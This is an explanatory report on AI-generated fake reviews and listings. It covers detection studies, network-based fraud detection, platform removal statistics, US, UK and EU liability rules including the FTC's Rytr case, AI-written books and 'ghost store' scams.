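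Participants judged 65.8% of the real reviews and 64.2% of the generated ones to be real, so they accepted both kinds at nearly the same rate. Individual scores had a spread of about 8 percentage points, compared with about 7 expected from pure guessing on 50 reviews, so there is little sign that some participants were skilled at telling the two apart. Participants who felt more confident were no more accurate.

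People often judged highly rated reviews to be fake, which helped them catch generated ones but also led them to reject real ones. Generated complaints were more likely to fool them. Being suspicious of positive reviews gives shoppers little protection, because the fakes that sellers buy for their own products are positive, and so are most genuine reviews.

Meng and colleagues use "fake" to mean machine-written, so their experiment tests whether people can tell that a machine wrote a review, not whether they can tell that the reviewer never used the product. Nobody checked whether the 25 Amazon reviews came from honest customers, and some could have been paid for. The sample is also small, and the prompt was probably more careful than many spammers' prompts. Participants could not look at a reviewer's history, as shoppers on a real site can.

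Some evidence suggests that the additional information does not help much. Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li studied Amazon shoppers in *Misinformation and Mistrust*. When participants saw example products, they repeatedly trusted those with paid reviews and suspected honest ones, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*. This suggests that fake reviews can hurt honest sellers, because shoppers who know that fakes exist but cannot identify them may discount good ratings that a product has earned.

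In Meng and colleagues' test, seven language models from early 2025 did no better than people at spotting fake reviews, with accuracies between 35.6% and 50%. The model that wrote the fakes identified only about 1% of them. The newer models that Desai and colleagues tested are far better at detecting machine-written text, but the real reviews in the Meng test averaged only 36 words, which gives any detector little text to analyze.

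### How many reviews are machine-written or fake

Much of the evidence on AI-written reviews comes from companies that sell protection against them. The main estimates are in Spero's *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated* (2025), The Transparency Company's *$300 Billion in Estimated Annual Consumer Harm Linked to Fake Reviews* (2024) and DoubleVerify's *The Hidden Threat of AI-Powered Fake App Reviews* (2025). A 2023 study for the UK government was done without that commercial interest, but its estimates cover all fake reviews, not only AI-written ones.

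| Estimate | What it covers | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spero (Pangram) | 30,000 front-page reviews of 500 Amazon best-sellers | Machine-written reviews | 3% |
| The Transparency Company | 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services | Suspicious reviews | Nearly 14% |
| The Transparency Company | The same 73 million | Partly or wholly machine-written reviews | About 3% |
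| DoubleVerify | Apps for phones and televisions | Apps with machine-written fake reviews | Over three times as many in 2024 as in 2023 |
| UK government | Products on third-party shopping sites | Likely fake reviews | At least 10% |

Pangram ran its own detector on the Amazon reviews and counted the 909 it flagged with high confidence as AI-generated. The true number could be higher, since short texts are hard to classify. It could also be lower. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human-written reviews, about 290 of the 909 would be mistakes. The front pages of best-sellers are also unusual, because these products have many reviews and only a few appear there.

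Of the flagged reviews, 74% gave five stars, compared with 59% of the others. The gap could come from sellers praising their own products, or from satisfied customers being more willing than dissatisfied ones to let a chatbot write for them. Pangram also found that 93% of the flagged reviews had a "Verified Purchase" badge, which Spero takes as a sign that the badge is no longer reliable. The badge was already unreliable before ChatGPT. Among the products He and colleagues tracked, 98% of the reviews Amazon later deleted had one, compared with 96% of those it kept.

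The Transparency Company used 170 signals, not just the text, to look for fake reviews. Its study covered only Google Maps reviews, according to the newsletter The Tynan Files, so it is weak evidence about shops that check purchases. The company was highly confident that 2.3 million reviews were partly or wholly machine-written. Even if all of those were fake, they would be less than a quarter of the roughly 10 million suspicious reviews, so most of the suspected fraud did not visibly involve AI.

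The company also reports that AI-generated reviews had grown by 80% a month since June 2023. This cannot be right as a steady monthly rate. Compounded until November 2024, it would multiply the number of reviews by about 22,000. If the 2.3 million reviews had followed this curve, fewer than 50 would have appeared in June 2023, yet the company told ABC News that they had begun to appear in large numbers by the middle of that year.

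*Generative AI is accelerating the spread of fake reviews and malicious apps* (Lazzaro, 2024) reports that DoubleVerify's researchers found tens of thousands of machine-written reviews supporting thousands of malicious apps. Some of these apps fake audio playback so that their makers can charge advertisers for listeners who don't exist. DoubleVerify judged half of one streaming app's reviews to be fake. The signs included near-identical style, five-star ratings even from reviewers who complained, and accounts with no activity outside that app store. A few reviews still contained a chatbot's statement that it was a language model.

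These findings show that the method is in use, but not what share of app reviews are fake. DoubleVerify started from apps it suspected of fraud, and a company that looks harder for such apps each year will find more of them.

Meng and colleagues report that the UK study estimated at least one review in ten was likely to be fake. The study used a machine-learning model based on the review text, reviewers' posting histories and the network of products they reviewed. This estimate is the most useful baseline for shops, but it is still a model's prediction, because nobody had a list of known fakes for the whole market.

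The true scale of fake reviews is unknown, according to Meng and colleagues. The often-repeated claim that 30% of online reviews are fake has no firm source, and it tends to circulate without a method, a date or a list of the sites it covers. Estimates can reach almost any percentage depending on which products are chosen. In one research collection, an average of 68% of each product's reviews are classed as fake, but the collection was built largely around products known to have paid-for reviews, so the figure can't be applied to a typical product. Outsiders also see only the fakes that a site has failed to remove, and they lack the account and payment data that would identify more.

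Surveys cannot reliably show how often consumers encounter fake reviews. In one reported by Digital Commerce 360 (2026), 82% of consumers said they had encountered a fake review in the past year. People do little better than chance when judging from the text whether a review is fake, so the figure measures how many suspect they have seen one. In another survey, from January 2026, 84% of Americans said they trusted online reviews.

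### When AI summarizes the reviews

Many shoppers no longer need to read individual reviews, because the shop puts a machine-written summary above them. Amazon introduced its summaries in August 2023. That month Brett Hollenbeck, one of the researchers behind the Facebook study, told Marketplace that the summaries would "immediately" be a target for manipulation.

Zhai and Ching (2026) argue in *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* that AI review summaries favour fakes even if sellers do nothing new. Amazon's software finds topics that many reviews mention, such as a kettle's noise or ease of cleaning. It then classifies the reviews on each topic as positive or negative, and a small language model turns the results into a paragraph. A review that mentions none of the common topics has no influence on the summary. Genuine customers write about many different things, such as a lid that catches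 on a low shelf. People who haven't used the product tend to praise the same general merits, so their reviews are more likely to count.

To test this, Zhai and Ching first examined archived reviews from sellers and reviewers whom earlier researchers had linked to manipulation. The likely fakes averaged 61 words, compared with 45 for other reviews, and were more similar to one another. When they grouped the reviews by topic, 50% of the likely fakes fell into a common group, compared with 42% of the rest. If the same percentages applied to the kettle example, where 20 of the 60 reviews (33%) are fake, fakes would make up about 37% of the reviews that shape the summary.

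They then collected Amazon's own summaries for 16,921 products from 163 popular searches in September 2025. Nobody knows which of these products have fake reviews, so they used two proxies. Fakes should be rare among products that Amazon sells itself, because Amazon very rarely manipulates reviews, and more common among products with low grades from RateBud, a site that rates the credibility of Amazon reviews.

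Zhai and Ching had a language model estimate the star rating that each summary paragraph implied. They compared products on the same page of search results and allowed for differences in the actual ratings. Summaries for Amazon's own products implied ratings about 0.07 stars lower than summaries for other sellers' products. Among the other sellers' products, those with low grades had summaries that implied ratings about 0.10 stars higher. Both differences are small compared with the 0.47 stars that 20 fake reviews added to the kettle's average. The gap between Amazon and other sellers disappeared among products costing more than $100. That fits fake reviews as the explanation, because a seller who refunds the purchase price pays more for each fake review of an expensive product.

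The estimated effect on sales is much larger. After Amazon introduced the summaries, the sales-rank numbers of its own products, which fall as sales rise, increased by about 11% relative to other products, while those of products with low RateBud grades fell by 17 to 20%. A difference of a tenth of a star in a summary's tone seems too small to move sales that much. The products came from search results in 2025, so suspicious products that had failed by then were less likely to be in the sample, and those that survived probably tended to have growing sales. Zhai and Ching found no significant difference in trends before the summaries appeared, which counts against this explanation but does not rule it out.

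The RateBud comparison has two other weaknesses. About 70% of the products in the suspicious group had a C grade, which RateBud describes as "good", although stricter grouping gave largely similar results. RateBud also uses the text of reviews to set grades. If it lowers grades for repetitive praise, the suspicious group is partly selected for the kind of reviews that the summaries favour, whether or not they are fake.

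Summaries may also lean positive for reasons unrelated to fraud. *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) reports a positive bias in AI summaries of ordinary consumer reviews. Holtz, who discussed the work, objected that Quan and Shen had tested only one summarizing model on one set of TripAdvisor reviews. A bias that affects all products equally would not explain Zhai and Ching's results, because they compare products with one another.

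The known fakes in Zhai and Ching's archive came from studies of paid reviewers, so their results do not show how machine-written fakes behave. A model can easily vary the wording enough to get past a filter for copied text. But if the seller's prompt contains only the product description, the reviews will probably still praise the same few features, and a summary that counts topics will count the repeated praise as agreement among many customers.

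## How platforms and regulators act against fake reviews

Besides the text of a review, a shop or review site can see which account posted it, when and from what device, whether that account bought the product, and what else it has reviewed. Language models have made the text a poor guide to fraud, but they have had less effect on the other evidence.

### Evidence from the text and the account

Detectors that judge reviews by their text can do very well in laboratory tests. For *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace* (2026), Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach generated 78,000 business reviews with six language models, 50 prompts and 117 tones. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to recognize machine-written reviews. On test reviews from the same collection, it scored an F1 of 99.98%. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are machine-written with the share of machine-written texts that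 the detector flags. The detector did worse on film reviews, news and Reddit posts from RAID, a general benchmark.

The near-perfect score came from reviews generated with the same models and prompts as the training data, so the detector only had to learn patterns in those models' output. Spammers may use other models or prompts. Research datasets also tend to contain a far higher share of machine-written text than real sites do. Suppose a detector catches 99% of machine-written reviews and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. Its F1 score is 99% if half the reviews are machine-written, but only 86% if 3% are.

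Platforms look for signs of fake reviews in account activity, which can be checked whether a person or a machine wrote the text. Google's *A look at how we tackle fake and fraudulent contributed content* gives the example of a new account in Bangkok that suddenly reviews car dealerships in Mexico City and restaurants in Chicago. Amazon says its software looks at sign-in activity, review history and relations to other accounts. Tripadvisor looks for sudden spikes in reviews and attempts to hide an internet address, according to NBC DFW's *Here's how many fake reviews Tripadvisor found on its website in 2024*. Tripadvisor's investigators also pose as review brokers. When a paid writer posts a review for them, they use the data attached to it to find the writer's earlier reviews.

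Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. A restaurant may get forty reviews in a weekend because it was on television, and guests at one hotel may all post from its wifi. A purchase record is better evidence that a reviewer has used the product, but the paid reviewers on Amazon buy the product too.

### How network detection works

Paid reviewers usually work for more than one seller, so the same people review different sellers' products, a pattern that isn't visible on a single product page. Suppose a shop has a million reviewers, and a kettle and a yoga mat from different sellers have 100 reviews each. If the reviewers were a random selection, the two products would share on average 100 × 100 / 1,000,000 = 0.01 reviewers. If each seller instead bought 40 of its reviews from the same pool of 400 people, the products would share about 40 × 40 / 400 = 4 paid reviewers, 400 times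 as many as expected by chance.

A program can find this group in four steps:

1. It lists the reviewers of every product.
2. It links any two products that have reviewers in common. The four products in the example will probably all be linked to one another.
3. It measures the pattern around each product. One measure, the clustering coefficient, is the share of a product's neighbours that are also linked to each other. The kettle's three neighbours form three pairs, all linked, so its coefficient is 1. A popular phone charger might be linked to a novel, a tent and a dog lead through three unrelated customers. If those products share no reviewers, its coefficient is 0.
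4. It compares these measures with those of products known to have bought reviews, or picks out unusually dense groups for an investigator to check.

Honest customers' purchases also overlap more than chance would predict. New parents, for example, may buy the same pram, cot and baby monitor, so a program that flagged every improbable overlap would wrongly flag the sellers of all three.

In *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2024), He, Hollenbeck and colleagues tested the method on about 1,500 products whose sellers they had seen recruiting reviewers on Facebook, and on 2,714 competing products. They trained a classifier on 80% of the products and tested it on the rest, using each kind of evidence separately and then all of them together.

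| Evidence used | Accuracy | Review buyers caught | Other products wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 82.1% | 79.7% | 16.1% |
| Ratings, timing and other review statistics | 81.1% | 74.8% | 14.2% |
| Words in the reviews | 77.0% | 55.9% | 7.1% |
| Images | 59.9% | 34.3% | 20.8% |
| All of these | 86.0% | 83.2% | 11.9% |

Network evidence was barely more accurate than review statistics. Its main advantage is that sellers cannot easily fake it. They can ask reviewers to wait or to vary their wording, but they still have to recruit from the limited number of people who sell reviews. The data are from 2019 and 2020, so the wording of reviews would probably be less useful for detecting fakes today.

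These error rates are too high for automatic punishment. If 500 of a shop's 10,000 products had bought reviews, the combined classifier would catch about 416 of them and wrongly flag about 1,130 others. Some products counted as wrongly flagged in the test may in fact have had bought reviews, because nobody had established that the competing products were honest. He et al. suggest that Amazon rank suspected products lower in its search results instead of banning their sellers. Bans would also give sellers a reason to buy fake reviews for their rivals. With demotion, though, a wrongly accused seller still loses sales and may never find out why.

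He and colleagues also tried the method without known cases, sorting about 65,000 home and kitchen products into 20 groups. Two groups, with only 3.4% of the products, contained about 70% of those whose sellers appeared to buy reviews. But the classifier that flagged these products relied heavily on the same network measures, so the result is weaker confirmation than it appears.

Network detection works poorly on new products, which have few reviews and therefore few links, as *Detecting Fake Reviewer Groups in Dynamic Networks* (2026) points out. Spammers can also evade it by using each account only once, so that no two products share a reviewer, at least where reviewers don't have to buy anything. But this can leave a product or business with an unusually high share of reviewers who have reviewed nothing else. Which?, a British consumer group, found a business on Trustpilot with a near-perfect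 score and 974 reviews, where 91% of the five-star ratings came from people who had never reviewed any other business. By comparison, first-time reviewers account for roughly a third of the reviews that Trustpilot receives in a year.

### What the removal figures show

The largest platforms report removing huge numbers of reviews. The latest Tripadvisor figure is for 2024, because the company reports only every two years.

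| Platform | Latest figure | Previous year |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "Hundreds of millions" of suspected fakes blocked in 2025 | Over 275 million |
| Google Maps | Over 292 million reviews blocked or removed in 2025 | Over 240 million |
| Trustpilot | 7.8 million fakes removed in 2025 | 4.5 million |
| Tripadvisor | 2.7 million fraudulent reviews stopped in 2024 | 2 million |

The platforms' totals are not comparable. *New ways we’re protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026) counts every review that broke Google's policies, which can include pranks and abuse as well as fakes. Google published over a billion reviews in the same year, so it rejected more than a fifth of the combined total of published and rejected reviews. Trustpilot removed 11% of submissions, and software made 91% of the removals, according to Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity*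 (2026). Trustpilot had removed about 7% the year before, based on the 61 million reviews reported in SalesTechStar's *Trustpilot Trust Report*. Amazon's *Ensuring Customers Have a Trustworthy Reviews Experience* does not give an exact number for 2025 or a total to compare it with.

A rising count can mean more fraud, better detection or more mistakes, because:

removals = fake reviews × detection rate + honest reviews × wrongful removal rate

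A site can remove more reviews without receiving more fakes. Suppose it receives 1 million fake reviews and 9 million honest ones in a year, catches 70% of the fakes and wrongly removes 1% of the honest ones, for a total of 790,000 removals. If the total rises to 990,000 the next year, there may have been about 29% more fakes. The total would also reach 990,000 with no increase in fakes if the detection rate rose to 90%, or if the wrongful removal rate rose to about 3.2%.

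Tripadvisor's figures are just as hard to interpret. Its removals rose by about a third in 2024, yet it also reported a 34% fall in attempts to post fakes, according to PhocusWire. If both figures were accurate and used the same definition of a fake, the share caught must have doubled. But Becky Foley, Tripadvisor's head of trust and safety, told CNBC that the company had also become stricter about reviews written in return for rewards. Removals can also fall for reasons unrelated to fraud. Google's count dropped by 20 million in 2020 because people went out less during the pandemic and wrote fewer reviews.

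To show what its count of fake reviews means, a platform would have to let outside investigators examine random samples of published and removed reviews, along with account and payment records. It would also need to publish the total number of submissions, keep its definition of a fake the same from year to year, and report how many people successfully appealed the removal of their reviews. Tripadvisor has published some of this information. Members disputed 244,000 reviews in 2024, and the company removed 28% of them. These figures show that its earlier checks missed some bad reviews, but not how many honest reviews those checks removed.

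### Honest reviewers whose reviews disappear

Some platforms remove AI-written reviews even when they are honest. Tripadvisor (2025) took down 214,000 reviews in 2024 that it judged to be AI-generated. Foley told CNBC that most AI-written reviews are not fake and come from ordinary travellers who want to polish their writing. If that is true of the ones Tripadvisor removed, it deleted more than 100,000 reviews of real trips. The company removes them to avoid a "sea of sameness".

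That is a reasonable concern for a site that people read for its variety, but the ban most affects reviewers writing in a second language, some of whom told ABC News that they use AI to get their wording right. Sherry He, who worked on the network study, also told ABC News that platforms should focus on fraudsters' behavior rather than discourage legitimate users from using AI. Amazon and Trustpilot are closer to that approach because they allow AI help with genuine reviews.

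Some scammers post fake one-star reviews of a business and demand money to remove them. When Google detects a spike in these reviews, it now removes the fakes and temporarily pauses all new reviews of the business, so honest customers also have to wait to post theirs.

### Who is liable for a fake review

The law treats the four parties to a fake review differently in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union:

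| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business that buys the review | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Broker | Liable for selling it | Liable for offering the service | Liable for submitting or commissioning it |
| Site that publishes it | Generally not liable for what outsiders post | Must take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fakes | Must disclose whether and how it checks that reviewers are customers |
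| Maker of the writing tool | Not liable just because someone might misuse it | Untested | No specific rule for reviews |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has had a rule against fake reviews since 21 October 2024. It bans reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product, and rewards that depend on whether a review is positive or negative. It also bans undisclosed reviews by insiders, supposedly independent review sites that a seller controls, the suppression of bad reviews and the sale of fake followers, according to National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026). Inside Privacy reports that the penalty can reach $53,088 per violation. If a court counted each review separately, 100 fake reviews could cost a seller up to $5.3 million.

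Enforcement began slowly. By late December 2025, the FTC had sent ten warning letters and accused one company, Growth Cave, of breaking the rule, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). In April 2026, the FTC accused the makers of TruHeight, a supplement advertised as making children taller, of using reviews by their own employees and offering customers rewards for five-star reviews. The final order imposed a $4 million judgment, but the FTC will collect only $750,000 because the defendants cannot pay the rest. In May, the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, which they say invented local repair businesses and posted five-star reviews for them.

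A handful of cases is unlikely to deter a seller overseas. Platforms can penalize such sellers more easily because they don't need to go to court. Tripadvisor, for example, can lower an offender's ranking for a year. Platforms also sue brokers. Amazon says it took legal action against 115 of them over two years, and that more than 40 brokers and related websites stopped trading as a result of its 2024 cases. But a broker who closes one site or group can open another. The trade continues openly, often through Facebook, as Osborne (2026) describes in *Five Stars Only*, a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project.

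British law puts more responsibility on the sites. Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned fake reviews and hidden incentives, and required anyone who publishes reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps against them. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can itself decide that a company has broken the law and fine it up to 10% of its global turnover. It checked more than 100 publishers of reviews and sent advisory letters to 54, and 90% of those 54 made changes, according to the CMA's *Fake and misleading reviews*. Under older law, it had already obtained promises from Amazon and Google. Google's included sanctions for businesses that benefit from fake reviews, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

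In March 2026 the CMA opened its first five review cases under the new act. It is examining whether the funeral company Dignity asked staff to write positive reviews, whether Pasta Evangelists offered undisclosed discounts for five-star reviews, and whether Just Eat's system inflated ratings. The other two cases concern one-star reviews that the review company Feefo moderated and that did not appear on the car sales site Autotrader. All five cases were still open in October (Cochrane, 2026, *Direct consumer enforcement*). None of the concerns the CMA has described involves machine-written text. The CMA does mention AI in its advice to shoppers, telling them to trust their instincts if a review seems too slick, but people in the British experiment on machine-written reviews did no better than chance at spotting them.

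Under a 2019 EU directive that has applied since May 2022, a business that shows consumer reviews must state whether and how it makes sure they come from people who bought or used the product. A site may do no checks if it says so, but a site that claims its reviews come from real customers must take reasonable and proportionate steps to verify this. The directive also bans commissioning false reviews.

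Individual EU countries also take action. Italy's competition authority fined Trustpilot €4 million in March 2026 after findings about the authenticity and representativeness of its reviews. Trustpilot disputes the findings and said it would appeal.

### The Rytr case and liability for tools

In September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, the maker of an AI writing assistant, of breaking the law by offering a feature that generated reviews. According to the complaint, subscribers could turn a little generic input into an unlimited number of detailed reviews, and some had produced hundreds or thousands, including reviews for garage door repair companies and sellers of "replica" designer handbags. The FTC argued that Rytr had given its customers the means to deceive and that the service was unfair because it would probably harm consumers. Rytr settled, and that December the FTC banned it for 20 years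 from selling any service that generates reviews, according to Inside Privacy.

The ban lasted a year. The FTC set it aside in December 2025, after a change of administration, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025). The White House had told the agency to review past orders that might burden AI development. Rytr agreed to both the ban and its removal, so no court has ruled on either side's argument.

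The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists three situations in which a supplier can be liable for its customers' deception: it wrote the deceptive material, it sold something inherently deceptive, or it knew or had reason to know that a customer would use its product to break the law. The FTC concluded that the complaint against Rytr established none of these. The complaint did not allege that anyone had published a fake review written with Rytr's writing tool, or that Rytr knew of one.

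The main argument against tool liability is that honest customers use the same tools. Andrew Ferguson, who opposed the case in 2024 and later became the FTC's chairman, wrote that a first draft can make reviewing "much more accessible", according to MediaPost's *AI Company Rytr Enabled Users To Create Fake Reviews, FTC Charges*. He also argued that the theory against Rytr would apply equally to the makers of pencils and printers. A ban on specialized review generators would probably achieve little, because general chatbots can do the same job. It would also barely change the cost of a fake review on Amazon, since most of that cost is the refunded purchase.

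The case for holding the maker of a tool like Rytr's liable is that the tool, unlike a pencil, can invent the experience that makes a review worth reading. For example, a customer might type only "kettle, five stars" and get back a story about a month of quiet breakfasts. A regulator can also act once against a toolmaker instead of pursuing thousands of sellers. The case is strongest against a service that produces reviews in bulk from almost no input, and weak against one that tidies a customer's own notes.

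The FTC's objection about evidence is more convincing than the comparison with pencils, and it doesn't rule out a better-supported case. In April 2026 Ferguson and Meador, the two commissioners who had set aside the Rytr order, backed the TruHeight case and stressed the importance of enforcement against those who use fake reviews. If a toolmaker could see that one subscriber was generating 3,000 reviews in the voices of different customers and posting them, it would have reason to know about the fraud. Holding companies to that standard would give them a reason to monitor what their customers write, which would take away some privacy, and a spammer could still switch to a downloaded model that no company monitors.

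## Fake product listings, AI-written books and invented shops

A fake listing misleads shoppers about a product or who is selling it, unlike a fake review, which misleads them about what other customers thought of the product. The term "fake listing" covers three different frauds, which harm different people.

In a *false description*, machine-written text or a generated picture makes a real product seem better than it is. For example, a shopper orders an oak table and gets a chipboard one. The buyer loses money or has to return the table, and a rival with accurate photographs loses the sale. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), a regulator, warns that sellers may use AI to make products look more sophisticated or better made than they are.

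A *worthless product* may match its listing, but it was made without care. Mass-produced AI books are the main example. The buyer usually loses only a few dollars, though a bad guide to edible mushrooms could lead to poisoning. The author of the book the buyer wanted loses a sale, and a careless biography spreads errors about its subject.

An *invented shop* is an online store whose operators misrepresent what it is. For example, they may run a website from overseas but present it as a family boutique in Melbourne. Customers may receive goods but often cannot get a refund, and a genuine boutique with a similar name may get the blame.

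### How a shop chooses what to show

A shop's search engine typically finds the listings that match a query and ranks them by how likely shoppers are to buy, estimated from past clicks and sales, price, delivery time and ratings. Sellers control the words in their listings, as site owners do on the web. A sales history is harder to fake, although bought reviews help. New listings have no history, so the shop has to guess how well they will sell or show them to a few shoppers and see how they respond. The shop may also favour new products. The romance novelist Coral Hart says Kindle's algorithm rewards authors who publish at least once a month, according to Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026).

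Sellers can also pay for a sponsored placement. Unlike most websites with display ads, a shop usually charges only when someone clicks, so it ranks the bids by what it expects to earn each time it shows the ad:

expected earnings = bid per click × probability of a click

Suppose an honest seller bids $1.00 per click to promote a kettle that 2% of shoppers would click on. The shop expects to earn 2 cents each time it shows the listing. A rival bids only 60 cents but uses a flattering generated picture that 5% would click on, so the shop expects 3 cents per showing and gives the rival the placement. In a common form of this auction, the winner pays just enough per click to match the runner-up's 2 cents per showing, which is 2 cents / 5%, or 40 cents. The false picture therefore gets the rival the placement and lowers the price of each click. The shop can correct for this by counting returns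 and complaints, but only after some people have bought the kettle.

When advertising is charged by the click, a listing nobody clicks on also costs the seller nothing in advertising. Suppose a new listing has a 1% chance of reaching the first page for some query. If a seller lists the same kettle 200 times with different titles and pictures, the chance that at least one listing reaches the first page is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. At 2 cents each, the 200 listings cost $4. The real chance is lower, because near-copies tend to fail together and shops try to merge or remove duplicates, though a language model makes the copies harder to recognize. Even a 20-cent listing fee would raise the total to $44.

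### Listings with error messages for titles

In January 2024 shoppers found Amazon products with titles such as "I cannot fulfill this request as it goes against OpenAI use policy", as Business Insider's *Amazon has been listing products with the title, 'I'm sorry'* (2024) reported. The products ranged from lawn chairs to Chinese religious tracts, according to an article reposted in Nexa's *Amazon products called “I cannot fulfill that request”*. The trade site ChannelX's *Sorry I cannot fulfill this request* (2024) found such titles on eBay too and blamed sellers who generate thousands of titles and publish them without checking. Amazon removed the listings and said it was improving its review systems, according to OECD's *AI Refusal Messages Flood Amazon with Bizarre Product Listings* (2024), a summary marked as AI-generated.

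These titles prove that sellers published text without reading it and that Amazon let it through, but not that anything was wrong with the lawn chairs. They also cannot be used to estimate how many listings are machine-written, because they reveal only the cases in which the chatbot refused.

### Foraging guides and imitation biographies

Mollman (2023) reported in Fortune that by early September 2023, Amazon and other retailers were selling chatbot-written mushroom guides that appeared to be the work of human experts. The New York Mycological Society warned that such books could "mean life or death", according to the technology news site 404 Media. The society's secretary, Trybuch, published a list of suspected titles. The warnings did not report any poisonings.

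Imitation biographies depend on a sudden rise in searches for a person's name. After Joseph Lelyveld, a former executive editor of The New York Times, died in January 2024, at least half a dozen biographies of him appeared on Amazon within days, several on the day he died. They described him as a chain smoker who had reported from Vietnam, but neither was true, according to Deccan Herald. A few weeks later, the journalist Kara Swisher published a memoir, and 404 Media found an imitation with a different woman on the cover directly below it in Amazon's search results.

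An AI-written biography of the activist Charlie Kirk, published in February 2025, became an Amazon best seller after Kirk was killed that September. Amazon removed it after dozens of scathing reviews, according to a New York Times report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Amazon Will Print Book-Length A.I. Gibberish on Demand*. The reporter, Kashmir Hill, began investigating after she learned of a $27 biography of herself that had been on sale for nearly a year. She could not trace its maker but found a retired security consultant who had produced hundreds of AI books, according to Six Colors' *Unauthorized AI biographies are all over Amazon*.

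### How many books are machine-written, and how they sell

Researchers have measured the scale of only one kind of listing, books. Amazon's monthly e-book releases rose from about 120,000 in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research paper *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*. Amazon says its own figures show less growth, but it will not share them, FlowingData (2026) reports.

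Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) published the NBER counts in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* and also ran Pangram's detector on more than 50,000 titles. It detected almost no AI text in books released before 2023, but some in 30% of books from 2023, 45% from 2024 and over 60% at times in 2025. The timing fits the rise in releases, which is good evidence that language models caused much of that rise.

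Machine-written books can have value for readers. Those in the study had fewer and lower ratings on average, but the gap in the number of ratings narrowed between 2023 and 2025. Much of that gap arose because less experienced and less successful authors were more likely to use AI. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, just over a third of it remained. They estimated that AI books raised consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, by about 7% in 2025. The abstract of a revised version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, describes the gain only as modest. The model treats whatever makes people buy a book as quality, so it may count a reader fooled by an imitation biography as having benefited.

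Authors may lose even if readers gain. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. It flagged more than a quarter of the text in 20% of the books, and these books accounted for 12.1% of sales around their launch. Their share of all sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026. The most successful one sold 80,431 copies for $643,000. The share of books flagged is lower than Reimers and Waldfogel's figures partly because it covers only fiction, requires more AI text, and leaves out books that hardly sold.

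The number of books in the sample that sold copies in a given quarter grew 19.2-fold in three years, while revenue grew only 8.9-fold. But the number of selling titles would have outgrown revenue even without AI, because the sample was almost empty in January 2023 and gradually accumulated older novels that still sold a copy or two. A fairer comparison counts only sales within 90 days of each book's release. By that measure, revenue per selling book fell between 2023 and 2025 in seven of eight genres, even among novels with no detected AI text. It rose 35% in the eighth, which combines fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, and where AI books appeared last and were least common. This suggests that AI books took money from human authors, though a change in readers' tastes could also explain the exception.

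Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors who were active before ChatGPT have since released more books. Both findings can be true, since an author can publish more and earn less from each book.

Readers' complaints give a rough idea of how many people feel cheated. For *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) collected 863 reviews of one to three stars for 78 Amazon bestsellers and had a language model score them. In about 4.4% of the reviews, the reviewer said that a machine had written the book. The share was 35% for books about generative AI, though that is only 13 of 37 reviews. Some reviewers cited evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist, while others used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow writing. Half of the critical reviews of the most suspected book blamed AI, but it still had 4.1 stars, so a shopper who looked only at the rating would have had no warning.

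None of these studies establishes how many books are worthless. Detectors measure how a text was written, sales measure demand, and complaints come only from readers who noticed something wrong and took the time to write. There is also no sound estimate of how many imitation biographies or dangerous guides exist. The known examples are those that journalists and victims happened to find.

### Shops that pose as local family businesses

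The ACCC calls invented shops ghost stores. A typical one claims to be a local boutique that has to close and is selling its stock at a heavy discount. The ACCC says customers receive cheap, mass-produced clothing at an inflated price. The operators buy targeted ads on Facebook and Instagram and often seem to use the online shop builder Shopify, according to a copy of the regulator's statement published by ICPEN, a network of consumer agencies.

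The ACCC says ghost stores often use AI-generated images to seem credible, and 10 Play's *‘Ghost Stores’ Masquerading As Local Businesses To Sell Cheap International Goods* mentions pictures of shop fronts that never existed. Stolen photographs would work too, but a suspicious shopper can trace those with an image search, while a newly generated picture has no original to find.

When the news agency AAP covered the problem, the ACCC had received at least 360 reports about 60 online retailers since the start of 2025. It had issued public warnings about four sites, including one that called itself Double Bay Boutique. Many customers said the shops refused refunds, offered only part of the money or did not reply. A consumer lawyer told AAP that there was "very little you can do" about a seller overseas. In November 2025, the ACCC warned that AI was making such shops harder to spot before Christmas,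 according to a Guardian article quoted in Pam's *Online ‘ghost stores’ capitalising on Christmas and Black Friday sales* (2025). Consumer NZ's *How to get your money back from 'ghost stores'* (2026) described ghost stores as a growing form of scam.

The 360 reports show that the problem exists, but they are not enough to estimate its size. Many disappointed customers never complain to a regulator, and the reports do not show how many of the 60 retailers used AI.

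Shoppers can still check details about a shop that its pictures don't show. Insurance Business' *ACCC warns on rise of ghost stores in Australia* lists several of the regulator's warning signs, including a supposedly Australian shop whose web address ends in .com rather than .com.au, an overseas returns address, and no phone number. The web address is a useful clue because only people and businesses with a connection to Australia can register a .com.au name.

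### Upload limits, AI labels and removal on complaint

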